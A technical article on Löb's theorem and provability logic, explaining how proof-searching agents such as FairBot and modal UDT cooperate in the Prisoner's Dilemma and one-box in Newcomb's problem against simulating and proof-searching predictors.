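# Löb's theorem and one-boxing by proof-searching agents in Newcomb's problem

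## Newcomb's problem, provability and Löb's theorem

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A player faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player can one-box, which means taking only the opaque box, or two-box, which means taking both. Some time earlier a predictor with an excellent record forecast the player's choice, and it put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the answer. There are four possible payoffs:

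| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Player one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The argument for two-boxing is that when the player chooses, the predictor has already filled the opaque box or left it empty, and in both columns of the table two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The argument for one-boxing compares the average winnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. If the predictor is right with probability p whichever choice the player makes, one-boxers average $1,000,000 × p and two-boxers average $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − p), so one-boxers do better on average once p is above 0.5005. If the predictor is right 65% of the time, one-boxers average $650,000 and two-boxers $351,000. Two-boxers reply that these averages compare people who faced different boxes, and that any given one-boxer would have had $1,000 more by taking both. One-boxers reply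 that players who reason this way are the ones who find the opaque box empty.

### Players made of code

Newcomb's problem doesn't specify how the predictor makes its forecasts, or therefore what connects the forecast to the choice. One way to specify this is to make the predictor and the player computer programs that can read each other's source code. A deterministic program's output is a mathematical fact about its code, so one can search for a proof of what the player will do.

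In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied programs of this kind in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They call the game, when played with an exchange of source code, analogous to Newcomb's problem. They also note that if two programs try to predict each other by simulation, neither ever finishes. Proofs can avoid this problem because a proof about a computation can be far shorter than the computation itself. For example, we can prove that the sum of any two odd numbers is even without adding every pair.

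Löb's theorem becomes relevant when both the player and the predictor in Newcomb's problem rely on proofs. The player is a program that acts on what it can prove about its own actions, a design called modal updateless decision theory (modal UDT). The predictor fills the opaque box if and only if it finds a proof that the player one-boxes. Let A1 be the sentence "the player one-boxes", A2 "the player two-boxes" and F "the opaque box is full". Exactly one of A1 and A2 is true. The player reasons about F, F depends on whether A1 is provable, and A1 depends on the player's reasoning. *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of an introduction to Löb's theorem by Patrick LaVictoire, briefly explains that the theorem turns up so often in the institute's work because it illustrates the self-reference that arises when an algorithm considers its own output as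 part of the universe.

A search through all possible proofs never ends if there is nothing to find, so no real program could act on the failure of such a search. Barasz and colleagues therefore idealize their agents as sentences of arithmetic, true if the agent cooperates and false if it defects, and prove their theorems about those sentences. They call this a "bait-and-switch" and defend it on the grounds that versions of the same theorems hold for programs that search only proofs up to some sufficiently large length.

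### What Peano arithmetic can express

Peano arithmetic, or PA, is the standard list of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The axioms fix how addition and multiplication work and include a principle of induction, which says that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. The axioms don't mention programs or proofs, but both can be coded as numbers. A formula is a finite string of symbols, so one can assign it a number, called its Gödel number. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so it can be given a number too. A mechanical check can then decide whether the number p codes a correct proof of the formula with number x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* writes this relation between p and x as Proof(p, x). "The formula with number x is provable" becomes "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)", which is an ordinary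 statement of arithmetic.

The same method works for programs. One number can code every step of a program's run, so "this program halts and outputs 1" becomes the claim that a number of a certain kind exists. PA is more than strong enough for this. Norrish's (2025) university lecture slides, *Computability and Incompleteness*, state that every recursive function (every function that some program computes) is representable in extensions of a much weaker theory, Q.

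Coding also allows sentences to refer to themselves. By Gödel's diagonal lemma, for any property C that arithmetic can express, there is a sentence B such that PA proves "B if and only if the number of B has property C". The counterpart in programming is quining, which lets a program obtain its own source code. A player can therefore search for proofs about its own output without paradox.

If a program halts with output 1, PA proves that it does, since a proof can give the number that codes the run and check it. Likewise, if a formula has a proof, PA proves that it has one. But when a formula has no proof, PA may be unable to prove that it has none, because there is no finite record to check.

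### True, provable, consistent, sound

"True", "provable", "consistent" and "sound" have distinct meanings in what follows. A sentence of arithmetic is true if it holds for the natural numbers. It is provable in PA if it follows from PA's axioms. A proof system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because contradictions are false.

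Consistency does not imply soundness. For example, suppose we add the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, the enlarged system is also consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (a special case of Löb's theorem), but the added axiom is false. Since an inconsistent PA would prove everything, a predictor working in the enlarged system could prove, for any player, that PA proves the player one-boxes. The predictor would never reach a contradiction that exposed the mistake.

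Truth and provability also differ. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G that is equivalent, in PA, to "G is not provable in PA". If PA proved G, it would have proved a falsehood. So if PA is sound, it does not prove G, and G is therefore true. This is the core of Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) verified both of Gödel's theorems in the proof checker Lean. Their version of the first theorem assumes soundness only for sentences claiming that some number with a mechanically checkable property exists, and their version of the second assumes only consistency.

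The player cannot skip proofs and consult truth directly from within arithmetic. By a theorem of Alfred Tarski that Norrish also lists, no formula of arithmetic defines truth in arithmetic. Provability is definable, and a program can search for proofs, which is why the agents in this literature act on proofs. The results about them generally assume that PA is sound, as nearly all mathematicians believe.

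### The rules of provability

Write □φ for "φ is provable in PA", and ⊥ for a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. Then ¬□⊥ ("it is not the case that ⊥ is provable") states that PA is consistent. The logic that governs □ is GL, after Gödel and Löb. Besides ordinary propositional reasoning it has these principles:

- Necessitation: if φ is a theorem, so is □φ. Anyone who has a proof can point to it.
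- Distribution: □(φ→χ) → (□φ→□χ). A proof of an implication and a proof of its first half join into a proof of its second half.
- □φ → □□φ. This is the earlier point about exhibiting a proof, now as a theorem of PA itself.
- Löb's axiom: □(□φ→φ) → □φ.

Necessitation applies only to theorems. It does not allow the step from "φ is true" to "φ is provable", and using it carelessly under an assumption will prove nearly anything. The third principle is redundant because it can be derived from Löb's axiom by substituting "φ and □φ" for φ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. It is listed because the proof of Löb's theorem uses it as a separate step.

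GL does not include the principle □φ→φ, which states that whatever PA proves is true. Every instance of it is true if PA is sound, but PA does not prove every instance. *Arithmetical and set-theoretic semantics of the logic of problems and propositions* (2026) compares provability in PA with truth. GL contains the modal formulas that PA proves however their variables are filled in. A second logic, GLS, adds □φ→φ, drops necessitation, and contains the formulas that are true however their variables are filled in. For example, GLS contains □⊥→⊥, but neither logic contains □(□⊥→⊥).

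Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL captures everything PA can prove about its own provability at this level of detail, and Saitou and Noguchi have also verified this theorem in Lean. No algorithm decides which sentences PA proves, but as Arbital's *Provability logic* notes, there is an algorithm that decides which formulas GL proves, and it is fast for formulas without variables. Questions about proof-searching players mostly reduce to such formulas, so a computer can check the answers.

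### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about a mirror image of Gödel's sentence. Take a sentence H that is equivalent, in PA, to its own provability. Is it provable? Either answer looks coherent. If H is provable then it is true, as it should be, and if H is not provable then it is false, which is also as it should be. Martin Löb answered three years later that H is provable, and he got this from something more general:

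Löb's theorem. If PA proves □φ→φ, then PA proves φ.

The proof uses the diagonal lemma to construct a sentence ψ that is equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". If PA proves □φ→φ, then it also proves the following:

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ→φ), by the choice of ψ.
2. ψ → (□ψ→φ), which is one half of line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ→φ), from line 2 by necessitation and distribution.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ→□φ), from line 3 by distribution again.
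5. □ψ → □□ψ, the third principle of GL.
6. □ψ → □φ, from lines 4 and 5.
7. □ψ → φ, from line 6 and the assumption that □φ→φ.
8. ψ, from line 7 and the other half of line 1.
9. □ψ, from line 8 by necessitation.
10. φ, from lines 7 and 9.

The proof uses the assumption about φ only at line 7. Up to that point the argument holds for any φ, and it gets only as far as □φ. The sentence ψ resembles the one in Curry's paradox, "if this sentence is true, then φ", from which the usual rules for truth let one derive any φ. With provability in place of truth, the derivation stops at line 6 unless we also assume □φ → φ. Formalizing the whole argument within PA gives Löb's axiom.

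Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where φ is ⊥. The formula □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which says that PA is consistent. If PA proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves a contradiction, so a consistent PA does not prove its own consistency. nLab's *Löb's theorem*, an entry in a collaborative mathematics encyclopedia, describes Löb's result as a generalization of Gödel's. Löb's theorem also follows from Gödel's. If PA proves □φ→φ, then PA plus ¬φ proves ¬□φ, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA plus ¬φ. So PA plus ¬φ proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem it is therefore inconsistent, which means PA proves φ. Some people find this proof easier to believe than the ten-line one above.

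### What the theorem forbids and what it allows

Someone who trusts PA accepts "if PA proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ. By Löb's theorem, however, PA proves this conditional for exactly those sentences φ that it proves. Suppose a player reasoning in PA wants to use the premise "if the predictor has a proof that I one-box, then I one-box". However obvious this looks from outside PA, the player can prove it in PA only if PA already proves A1, the statement that the player one-boxes.

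Löb's theorem can also be used to prove things. If PA proves that φ follows from φ's own provability, then PA proves φ. This works even though such circular support would be worthless in most settings. The simplest example is a program that outputs 1 if and only if it finds a proof in PA that it outputs 1. PA can verify from the source code that if such a proof exists, the program outputs 1. By Löb's theorem, the proof therefore exists, and the program finds it and outputs 1.

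Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to design programs that cooperate. Their agent FairBot cooperates with an opponent if and only if it finds a proof in PA that the opponent cooperates with it. Suppose two FairBots meet, perhaps written in different programming languages, and let B1 and B2 mean "the first cooperates" and "the second cooperates". Their code gives □B1→B2 and □B2→B1. If "B1 and B2" is provable, then B1 and B2 are each provable, so both hold. PA thus proves that "B1 and B2" follows from its own provability, so by Löb's theorem it also proves "B1 and B2", and the two programs cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev found this argument first, in an unpublished draft.

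Mutual defection seemed just as coherent beforehand, but the same paper observes that the programs cooperate because each one's rule ties cooperation to finding a proof. Löb's theorem does not always lead to the better outcome. If each program instead defected if and only if it found a proof that the other defects, the same reasoning would prove that both defect. Whether self-support helps or harms an agent therefore depends on which action the agent takes when it finds a proof.

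### Sentences that refer to their own provability

Henkin's sentence, Gödel's sentence and the FairBots each give a condition on a sentence p in terms of what PA proves about p. For such a condition to define a sentence, there should be a sentence that meets it, and preferably only one. The fixed-point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, guarantees both. If every occurrence of p in a modal formula C(p) is inside some □, then there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ C(B), and any other formula with this property is provably equivalent to B.

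The restriction to occurrences inside a □ excludes the liar condition, p ↔ ¬p, which no sentence satisfies. It allows Gödel's condition, p ↔ ¬□p, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the solution as ¬□⊥. The sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability is therefore provably equivalent to the statement that PA is consistent, which contains no self-reference. Algorithms can compute such solutions from their conditions.

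The theorem extends to several sentences at once, which Newcomb's problem requires because A1 depends on what is provable about F, and F on what is provable about A1. Barasz and colleagues also show that uniqueness carries over from modal formulas to sentences of arithmetic. If PA proves that two sentences meet the same condition of this kind, then PA proves them equivalent. Two such agents therefore behave toward each other as their modal formulas specify, regardless of the programming language, the coding or the order of the lines. Because there is only one solution, Henkin's worry that either answer might be possible also disappears.

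### Evaluation by worlds

In a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, every sentence built from ⊥, the propositional connectives and □ has a truth value at each world. The contradiction ⊥ is false at every world, the connectives work as usual within each world, and □φ is true at world n exactly when φ is true at every world below n.

The formula ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. World 0 has no worlds below it, so □⊥ holds there vacuously and ¬□⊥ is false. Every world from 1 on has a lower world, at which ⊥ fails, so □⊥ is false and ¬□⊥ is true.

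PA proves a variable-free sentence exactly when the sentence holds at every world of the chain. Icard and Joosten (2012), in *Provability and interpretability logics with restricted realizations*, derive this from Solovay's theorem and the fact that the value of such a sentence at a point in any model of GL depends only on the point's rank, the length of the longest path down from it. Since ¬□⊥ fails at world 0, PA does not prove it, which is Gödel's second theorem again. As one moves up the chain, the value of each variable-free sentence eventually stops changing, and that final value is the sentence's truth value in arithmetic.

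*On the share of closed IL formulas which are also in GL* (2013) states a normal form that explains this. Every variable-free formula of GL is equivalent to a combination, by "and", "or" and "not", of ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on. The formula with k boxes in front of ⊥ is true at the worlds below k and false from world k on, so all the pieces of a given combination are false far enough up the chain. If PA is sound, they are all false in arithmetic too, since PA proves neither a contradiction nor that it proves one. The combination therefore has the same truth value in arithmetic as it has far enough up the chain.

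The low worlds describe ways arithmetic could be, as far as PA can prove. In world 0, PA is inconsistent and proves everything. In world 1, PA is consistent but proves itself inconsistent. These descriptions are false, but PA cannot rule them out, so a sentence that fails in one of them is not a theorem of PA, even if it is true.

The method also solves self-referential conditions. If every p on the right-hand side is inside a □, the value of p at world n depends only on its values at lower worlds, so working up from the bottom determines every value. This is why solutions exist and are unique, at least for conditions without other variables. Here are four programs, where p stands for "the program outputs 1".

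| The program outputs 1 if and only if | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above | Equivalent to | Status of p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PA proves p | true | true | true | ¬⊥ | true, and PA proves it |
| PA does not prove p | false | true | true | ¬□⊥ | true, but PA does not prove it |
| PA proves ¬p | true | false | false | □⊥ | false, but PA does not refute it |
| PA does not prove ¬p | false | false | false | ⊥ | false, and PA refutes it |

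The first row is Henkin's sentence and the second is Gödel's. In the second row, □p holds vacuously at world 0, so p is false there. That makes □p false, and therefore p true, at every later world.

Löb's axiom looks less strange in this setting, where Löb's theorem is mathematical induction along the chain of worlds. Suppose □(□φ→φ) holds at world n, so that □φ→φ holds at every world below n. World 0 is the base case, where □φ is vacuously true and so φ holds. At world 1, φ holds at every lower world, so □φ is true and φ holds again. Repeating this step shows that φ holds at every world below n, so □φ holds at n.

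### Stronger axioms

PA cannot prove its own consistency. We can add its consistency as an axiom, but the new system cannot prove its own consistency either. Repeating this step gives a sequence of systems in which PA+0 is PA, and PA+(n+1) adds to PA+n the axiom that PA+n is consistent. Barasz and colleagues write the axiom added at step n+1 as ¬□ⁿ⁺¹⊥, where □ⁿ⁺¹ stands for n+1 boxes in a row. If PA is sound, so is every system in the sequence.

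Each step discards the lowest remaining world. The formula with n boxes in front of ⊥ is true exactly at worlds 0 to n−1, so an axiom that denies it excludes exactly those worlds. PA+n therefore proves a variable-free sentence if and only if the sentence holds at every world from n on. For example, PA+1 excludes world 0, so it proves ¬□⊥. The formula □ₙφ, which means "φ is provable in PA+n", holds at world m if φ holds at every world that is at least n and below m.

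The extra strength of PA+1 is mostly useful for proving that other proof searches fail. DefectBot, in the same paper, defects unconditionally. PA proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no PA-proof that DefectBot cooperates, because an inconsistent PA would also prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA+1 proves that no such proof exists. This difference matters for PrudentBot, a more discriminating agent in the paper, which cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. If PrudentBot used PA for both proofs, it would no longer cooperate with a copy of itself.

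The same gap occurs in Newcomb's problem even for players that do no reasoning. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves A1, so that F ↔ □A1. If the player is a program with one-boxing built in, A1 holds at every world, so F does too, and PA proves that the box is full. If the player has two-boxing built in, A1 fails at every world, so F is true at world 0 and false from world 1 on. The box is then empty, which PA+1 proves but PA does not.

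## The agent that acts on proofs, and a predictor that runs it

A program with one-boxing built in wins the million without any reasoning. It is harder to write a program that reads the description of an unfamiliar decision problem and works out what to do. The designs below grew out of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, divides UDT into two ideas. First, an agent should choose a policy, a plan that assigns an action to every possible observation, before it takes any observation into account. Second, the agent should evaluate a policy by what would follow if its decision algorithm output that policy wherever anyone runs the algorithm.

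In Newcomb's problem the player learns nothing before choosing, so a policy is just an action and only the second idea matters. If the predictor made its forecast by running the player's algorithm, the forecast varies with the choice. This leaves open what "would follow" means for a deterministic program, which has only one possible output. Vladimir Slepnev proposed defining it by what one can prove.

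### A universe that calls the agent twice

Slepnev wrote the whole decision problem as a program, with the agent as a subprogram inside it. In his 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, the world program for Newcomb's problem works roughly like this:

```
universe():
    if agent() = one-box:  opaque = 1,000,000
    otherwise:             opaque = 0
    if agent() = one-box:  return opaque
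    otherwise:             return opaque + 1,000
```

The first call to the agent is the prediction, and the second is the actual choice. This simulating predictor runs the agent's program, so its prediction depends only on what the agent does. The agent has the source code of both programs, including its own.

If agent() returns "one-box", both calls return "one-box", so the opaque box holds $1,000,000 and the universe pays out that amount. If it returns "two-box", the opaque box is empty and the universe pays $1,000. PA can carry out both derivations, so it proves "A1 implies $1,000,000" and "A2 implies $1,000". Neither derivation depends on the agent's code, so both hold whatever that code is.

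The two calls don't have to go to the same code either. If the predictor ran a differently written program that PA proves equivalent to the agent, the same two implications would be theorems. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage of acting on proofs, because the agent can identify its copies in the environment through proofs, without being told where they are.

### Searching proofs up to a fixed length

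Slepnev's agent of 2010 is an ordinary program that always halts. It has a built-in limit L on the length of the proofs it examines:

```
agent():
    for every proof of length at most L:
        if it proves "agent() = a implies universe() = u":
            record the pair (a, u)
    return the a from the recorded pair with the largest u
```

In Newcomb's problem, the search finds the two implications above. If it finds no others, the agent one-boxes, because $1,000,000 is the larger payout. But it might find others, because the agent takes only one of the actions and an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If the agent doesn't two-box, then "A2 implies a billion dollars" is true, and a proof of it would make the comparison of payouts unreliable.

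A reader of the post explained why this doesn't happen. Suppose the agent takes action x rather than y. If the search had found two different payouts for y, then y would imply a contradiction, and therefore any payout, including one larger than the payout recorded for x. The agent would then have taken y. So the search finds only one payout for y, the one that follows from the universe's code. It also finds only one for x, because the agent does take x and a sound system can't prove two payouts for an action the agent takes. The limit L must be large enough to allow the few extra lines that lead from the contradiction to the larger payout.

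The agent makes the implication's premise true by acting on the implication, so the implication is not just vacuously true. Slepnev found this strange enough to advise reading the explanation more than once.

### A halting oracle and the chicken rule

The limit L was unsatisfactory. Slepnev called it a magic constant, because nothing in the universe program determines what it should be. Removing it creates another problem, since an agent that stops at the first proof it finds may stop at a silly one. In December 2011 he described a different agent, based on an idea he shared with Vladimir Nesov, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports, for any program, whether the program ever stops. If one asks it about a program that goes through all proofs in search of φ, the answer reveals whether PA proves φ. With such an oracle the agent can search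 all proofs, and it can also act on the fact that a search fails:

```
agent():
    for each action a:
        if PA proves "agent() ≠ a", return a
    for each action a:
        find a u such that PA proves "agent() = a implies universe() = u"
        if there is none, give up
    return the action with the largest u
```

The first loop is the chicken rule, also called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent can prove that it won't take an action, it takes that action. Nesov wrote in the comments that he had found the rule in explicit form that April, while working on agents without oracles. Slepnev posted a thought experiment with an oracle a few days before the December post, and Nesov noticed that the rule gave a much neater result there.

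Slepnev's proof that this agent one-boxes consists of two lemmas.

Lemma 1. PA proves "A1 implies $1,000,000" and "A2 implies $1,000". This is the derivation from the universe's code.

Lemma 2. If PA is sound, it proves no other payout for either action. Suppose it proved "A1 implies $42". Together with Lemma 1, this would let PA prove that A1 implies two different payouts, and therefore that the agent doesn't one-box. The chicken rule would then make the agent one-box, so PA would have proved a falsehood. The same reasoning applies to A2.

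The second loop therefore finds $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing, and the agent one-boxes.

More generally, if PA is sound, the chicken rule ensures that PA never proves "agent() ≠ a" for any action a, so adding "agent() = a" to PA always gives a consistent theory. Nesov described the rule as a way of generating a consistent theory of the consequences of each action, even though the agent takes only one. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a similar rule for agents that use probabilities, in which an agent that is too sure it will take an action takes a different one.

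### Modal UDT

In 2014 Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, restated the oracle agent in provability logic in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*. That agent lists every provable sentence of the form "if I take this action, then this outcome results", picks a sentence with the best outcome, and takes the action in it. If several actions are tied, it takes the one that comes first in a fixed order. An equivalent version, which Soares and Fallenstein also use, searches outcomes from best to worst and stops at the first success. This is modal UDT:

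```
agent():
    for each outcome u, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "agent() = a implies universe() = u", return a
    return the default action
```

Modal UDT takes a default action if every proof search fails. There are finitely many outcomes and actions, so the agent consults the oracle finitely many times.

The code no longer includes the chicken rule, and Slepnev remarked in the comments that he had forgotten why the earlier agent needed it. Demski pointed out that modal UDT contains a version of it implicitly. If PA proved that the agent doesn't take action a, it would also prove that a implies the best outcome on the list, since a false premise implies anything. The agent would find this proof on its first pass and take a, unless it had already found such a proof for an earlier action. The 2011 agent lacks this protection because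 it looks for only one payout per action, so without the rule it might accept an absurd one.

Soares and Fallenstein don't consider the need for a halting oracle a serious drawback, because they intend the procedure to define the best choice, not to be run.

### From programs to modal formulas

Provability logic applies to sentences of arithmetic, but modal UDT is a program with an oracle. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, a tutorial on Slepnev's construction, explains how to connect the two. Arithmetic can express "program m halts and returns n" even for programs with a halting oracle. PA can verify the output of any ordinary program that halts, but it can't always do this for a program with an oracle, because some of the oracle's answers are that no proof exists.

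Slepnev illustrates the translation with an offer of chocolate in his slides *Models of decision-making based on logical counterfactuals*. An agent gets chocolate if it answers yes. It answers yes if PA proves that yes leads to chocolate, and otherwise it answers no. Let Y mean "the agent answers yes" and C "the agent gets chocolate". One can read two equivalences off the code, and PA proves both:

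- Y ↔ □(Y→C)
- C ↔ Y

Substituting Y for C gives Y ↔ □(Y→Y). PA proves the tautology Y→Y, so Y is true and PA proves it, and the agent gets its chocolate. If the offer changes so that answering no earns the chocolate, the second equivalence becomes C ↔ ¬Y, and Y ↔ □(Y→¬Y) simplifies to Y ↔ □¬Y. The solution is Y ↔ □⊥. If PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so the agent answers no and again gets the chocolate.

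Larger problems can be solved the same way. One writes an equivalence for each action and each outcome, eliminates the outcomes by substitution, and solves for the actions. The fixed-point theorem applies because every variable in the agent's formulas is inside a □, since the agent only checks what is provable. The formulas for the universe can also contain the actions outside any □, because the universe can run the agent. Fallenstein proposed this asymmetry, in a comment on Slepnev's post, as the general definition of a decision theory and a decision problem in this setting.

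For Newcomb's problem with a simulating predictor, the universe's code gives:

- F ↔ A1
- $1,001,000 ↔ A2 and F
- $1,000,000 ↔ A1 and F
- $1,000 ↔ A2 and not F
- $0 ↔ A1 and not F

The outcomes $1,001,000 and $0 each contradict the first line. They stay on the agent's list anyway, because modal UDT has no advance information about which outcomes are attainable.

### Why modal UDT one-boxes

Let modal UDT try one-boxing before two-boxing for each outcome. It starts with $1,001,000.

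1. Suppose PA proves "A1 implies $1,001,000". It also proves "A1 implies $1,000,000", so it proves that the agent doesn't one-box. But the agent finds this proof in its very first search and one-boxes. PA has proved a falsehood.
2. Suppose instead that the first search fails and PA proves "A2 implies $1,001,000". It also proves "A2 implies $1,000", so it proves that the agent doesn't two-box. The agent finds this proof and two-boxes, and again PA has proved a falsehood.
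3. If PA is sound, then, both searches fail and the agent moves on to $1,000,000. It first looks for a proof of "A1 implies $1,000,000", which exists, so it one-boxes.

The predictor ran the same program and filled the opaque box, and the agent collects $1,000,000. The agent never reaches its default action, so the choice of default does not affect the result.

This argument relies on the soundness of PA and does not use Löb's theorem. The agent's one-boxing follows from a short proof about payouts and the absence of proofs about two impossible payouts, whereas the cooperation of two FairBots follows from its own provability.

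PA can't reproduce the argument, because the third step assumes that PA is sound. One reader of the 2010 post asked why the agent, having found both implications, doesn't conclude that it won't two-box because one-boxing pays more, and so reach a contradiction. To conclude this, the agent would have to rule out further proofs with higher payouts, and PA can't prove that none exist. If PA could prove that the agent one-boxes, it would also prove "A2 implies $1,001,000", and the agent would two-box.

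### The check by worlds

The whole agent reduces to a short formula in this problem. Since $1,001,000 is contradictory, "A1 implies $1,001,000" amounts to ¬A1, and "A2 implies $1,001,000" amounts to ¬A2, which is the same as A1. The search for "A1 implies $1,000,000" always succeeds. So modal UDT one-boxes if PA proves ¬A1, otherwise two-boxes if PA proves A1, and otherwise one-boxes:

A1 ↔ (□¬A1 or ¬□A1)

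The agent of 2011 satisfies the same equivalence, if its chicken rule also considers one-boxing first. Since solutions are unique, PA proves that the two agents make the same choice here. Evaluating the formula from world 0 upward gives:

| World | First successful search | Action | Payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "A1 implies $1,001,000", because everything is provable | one-box | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | "A2 implies $1,001,000", because A2 is false at world 0 | two-box | $1,000 |
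| 2 and above | "A1 implies $1,000,000" | one-box | $1,000,000 |

At world 2, the search for "A1 implies $1,001,000" fails because the agent one-boxes at world 0 and gets less than that. The search for "A2 implies $1,001,000" fails because the agent two-boxes at world 1 and gets $1,000. Both counterexamples still apply at every higher world, so the action never changes again.

A1 is therefore true, which agrees with the proof. PA doesn't prove A1, because A1 fails at world 1. PA+1 doesn't prove A1 either, because it excludes only world 0. PA+2 excludes worlds 0 and 1 and proves that the agent one-boxes.

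If the agent tries two-boxing first, the formula becomes A1 ↔ ¬□A1. "The agent one-boxes" is then Gödel's sentence, which PA+1 proves and PA does not. The agent now two-boxes only at world 0. So the order in which modal UDT considers its actions doesn't change what it does against this predictor, but it changes how strong a system one needs to prove that it one-boxes.

Including the unattainable $1,001,000 in the list of outcomes also matters. If we remove it and keep one-boxing first in the order of actions, the agent starts by searching for a proof of "A1 implies $1,000,000". This search succeeds at every world, so even PA proves that the agent one-boxes. PA therefore also proves "A2 implies $1,000,000". That proof is spurious, but the agent has already found the proof that makes it one-box. Fallenstein observed in the same comments that modal UDT finds spurious proofs only when it gets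 the best possible outcome anyway.

### What happens if the axioms are consistent but unsound

In his 2011 post, Slepnev first wrote that a violation of Lemma 2 would make the proof system inconsistent. After a reader objected, he changed "inconsistent" to "unsound". The correction matters because an agent with consistent axioms can still lose the million.

Suppose modal UDT searches for proofs in the earlier example of a consistent but unsound system, PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", again trying one-boxing first. The axiom implies that the enlarged system proves everything. The system therefore proves that the agent's first search succeeds and that the agent one-boxes. So it also proves that the agent doesn't two-box, and hence that "A2 implies $1,001,000".

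The actual agent first looks for a proof of "A1 implies $1,001,000". No such proof exists, because the system already proves that the agent one-boxes and gets $1,000,000, and a proof of "A1 implies $1,001,000" would make the system inconsistent. The second search finds a proof of "A2 implies $1,001,000", so the agent two-boxes. The predictor foresaw this by running the agent's program, and the payout is $1,000. This is the behavior in the table at world 1, where PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency.

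*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* attributes the agent's protection to the consistency of PA, but consistency is enough only for the action the agent tries first. If PA proved ¬A1, it could also verify that the agent's first search succeeds, so it would prove A1 as well and be inconsistent. For two-boxing, when it comes second, PA must also not prove its own inconsistency. Soundness guarantees this, and the axioms of PA+2 add it as an assumption.

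### The agent has to be reasoning about itself

The protection disappears if modal UDT's search procedure evaluates another program's options. Suppose we use it to find the best action for a program that is hard-coded to one-box and faces the same simulating predictor. PA proves that this program doesn't two-box, so it proves "A2 implies $1,001,000", and the procedure recommends two-boxing. PA hasn't proved anything false, because the program one-boxes regardless of the recommendation. Soares and Fallenstein give a similar example with three actions and take it as a sign that implication may be the wrong way to formalize "what would happen if".

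When modal UDT evaluates its own options, its recommendation is also its action, so a proof that it avoids an action would refute itself. It still needs to prove that the good action leads to the good outcome. Soares and Fallenstein warn that PA may be too weak to prove this when other programs in the environment are searching for proofs about what the agent will do. If the predictor simulates the agent, the proof takes a few lines, because F ↔ A1. With a proof-searching predictor, F ↔ □A1 holds instead, so "A1 implies $1,000,000" no longer follows from the universe's code alone.

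## A predictor that searches for a proof, and the Löbian case for one box

The proof-searching predictor has the player's source code but never runs it. It fills the opaque box if and only if PA proves that the player one-boxes:

```
predictor():
    if PA proves "player() = one-box":  opaque = 1,000,000
    otherwise:                          opaque = 0
```

In symbols, F ↔ □A1. Like modal UDT, the predictor has a halting oracle. Replacing F by □A1 in the four payouts gives:

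| Payout | Formula | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| $1,001,000 | A2 and □A1 | The player two-boxes, although PA proves that it one-boxes |
| $1,000,000 | A1 and □A1 | The player one-boxes, and PA proves it |
| $1,000 | A2 and ¬□A1 | The player two-boxes, and PA has no proof to the contrary |
| $0 | A1 and ¬□A1 | The player one-boxes, but PA can't prove it |

With a predictor that searches for a proof, unlike one that simulates the player, the universe's code doesn't rule out payoffs of $1,001,000 or $0. Whether either payoff can occur depends on what PA can prove about the particular player.

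### How this predictor could be wrong

A simulating predictor is accurate because F ↔ A1 follows from its code. For a proof-searching predictor, accuracy means □A1 ↔ A1, and the two directions hold for different reasons.

The implication □A1→A1 means that the predictor never fills the box for a two-boxer. If PA is sound, this is true of every player. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove the implication only for players it also proves to be one-boxers. For any other player, PA can't rule out that the player takes both boxes when the box is full and gets $1,001,000.

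The implication A1→□A1 means that the predictor never misses a one-boxer. Soundness doesn't guarantee this, since a sound system can fail to prove something true. But the implication holds for any player that is an ordinary program, since PA can verify the output of every such program that halts. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, a 2015 forum post, proves both implications for a player that halts within a known number of steps. It proves □A1→A1 in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to prove that PA is sound. It proves A1→□A1 from the record of the player's run.

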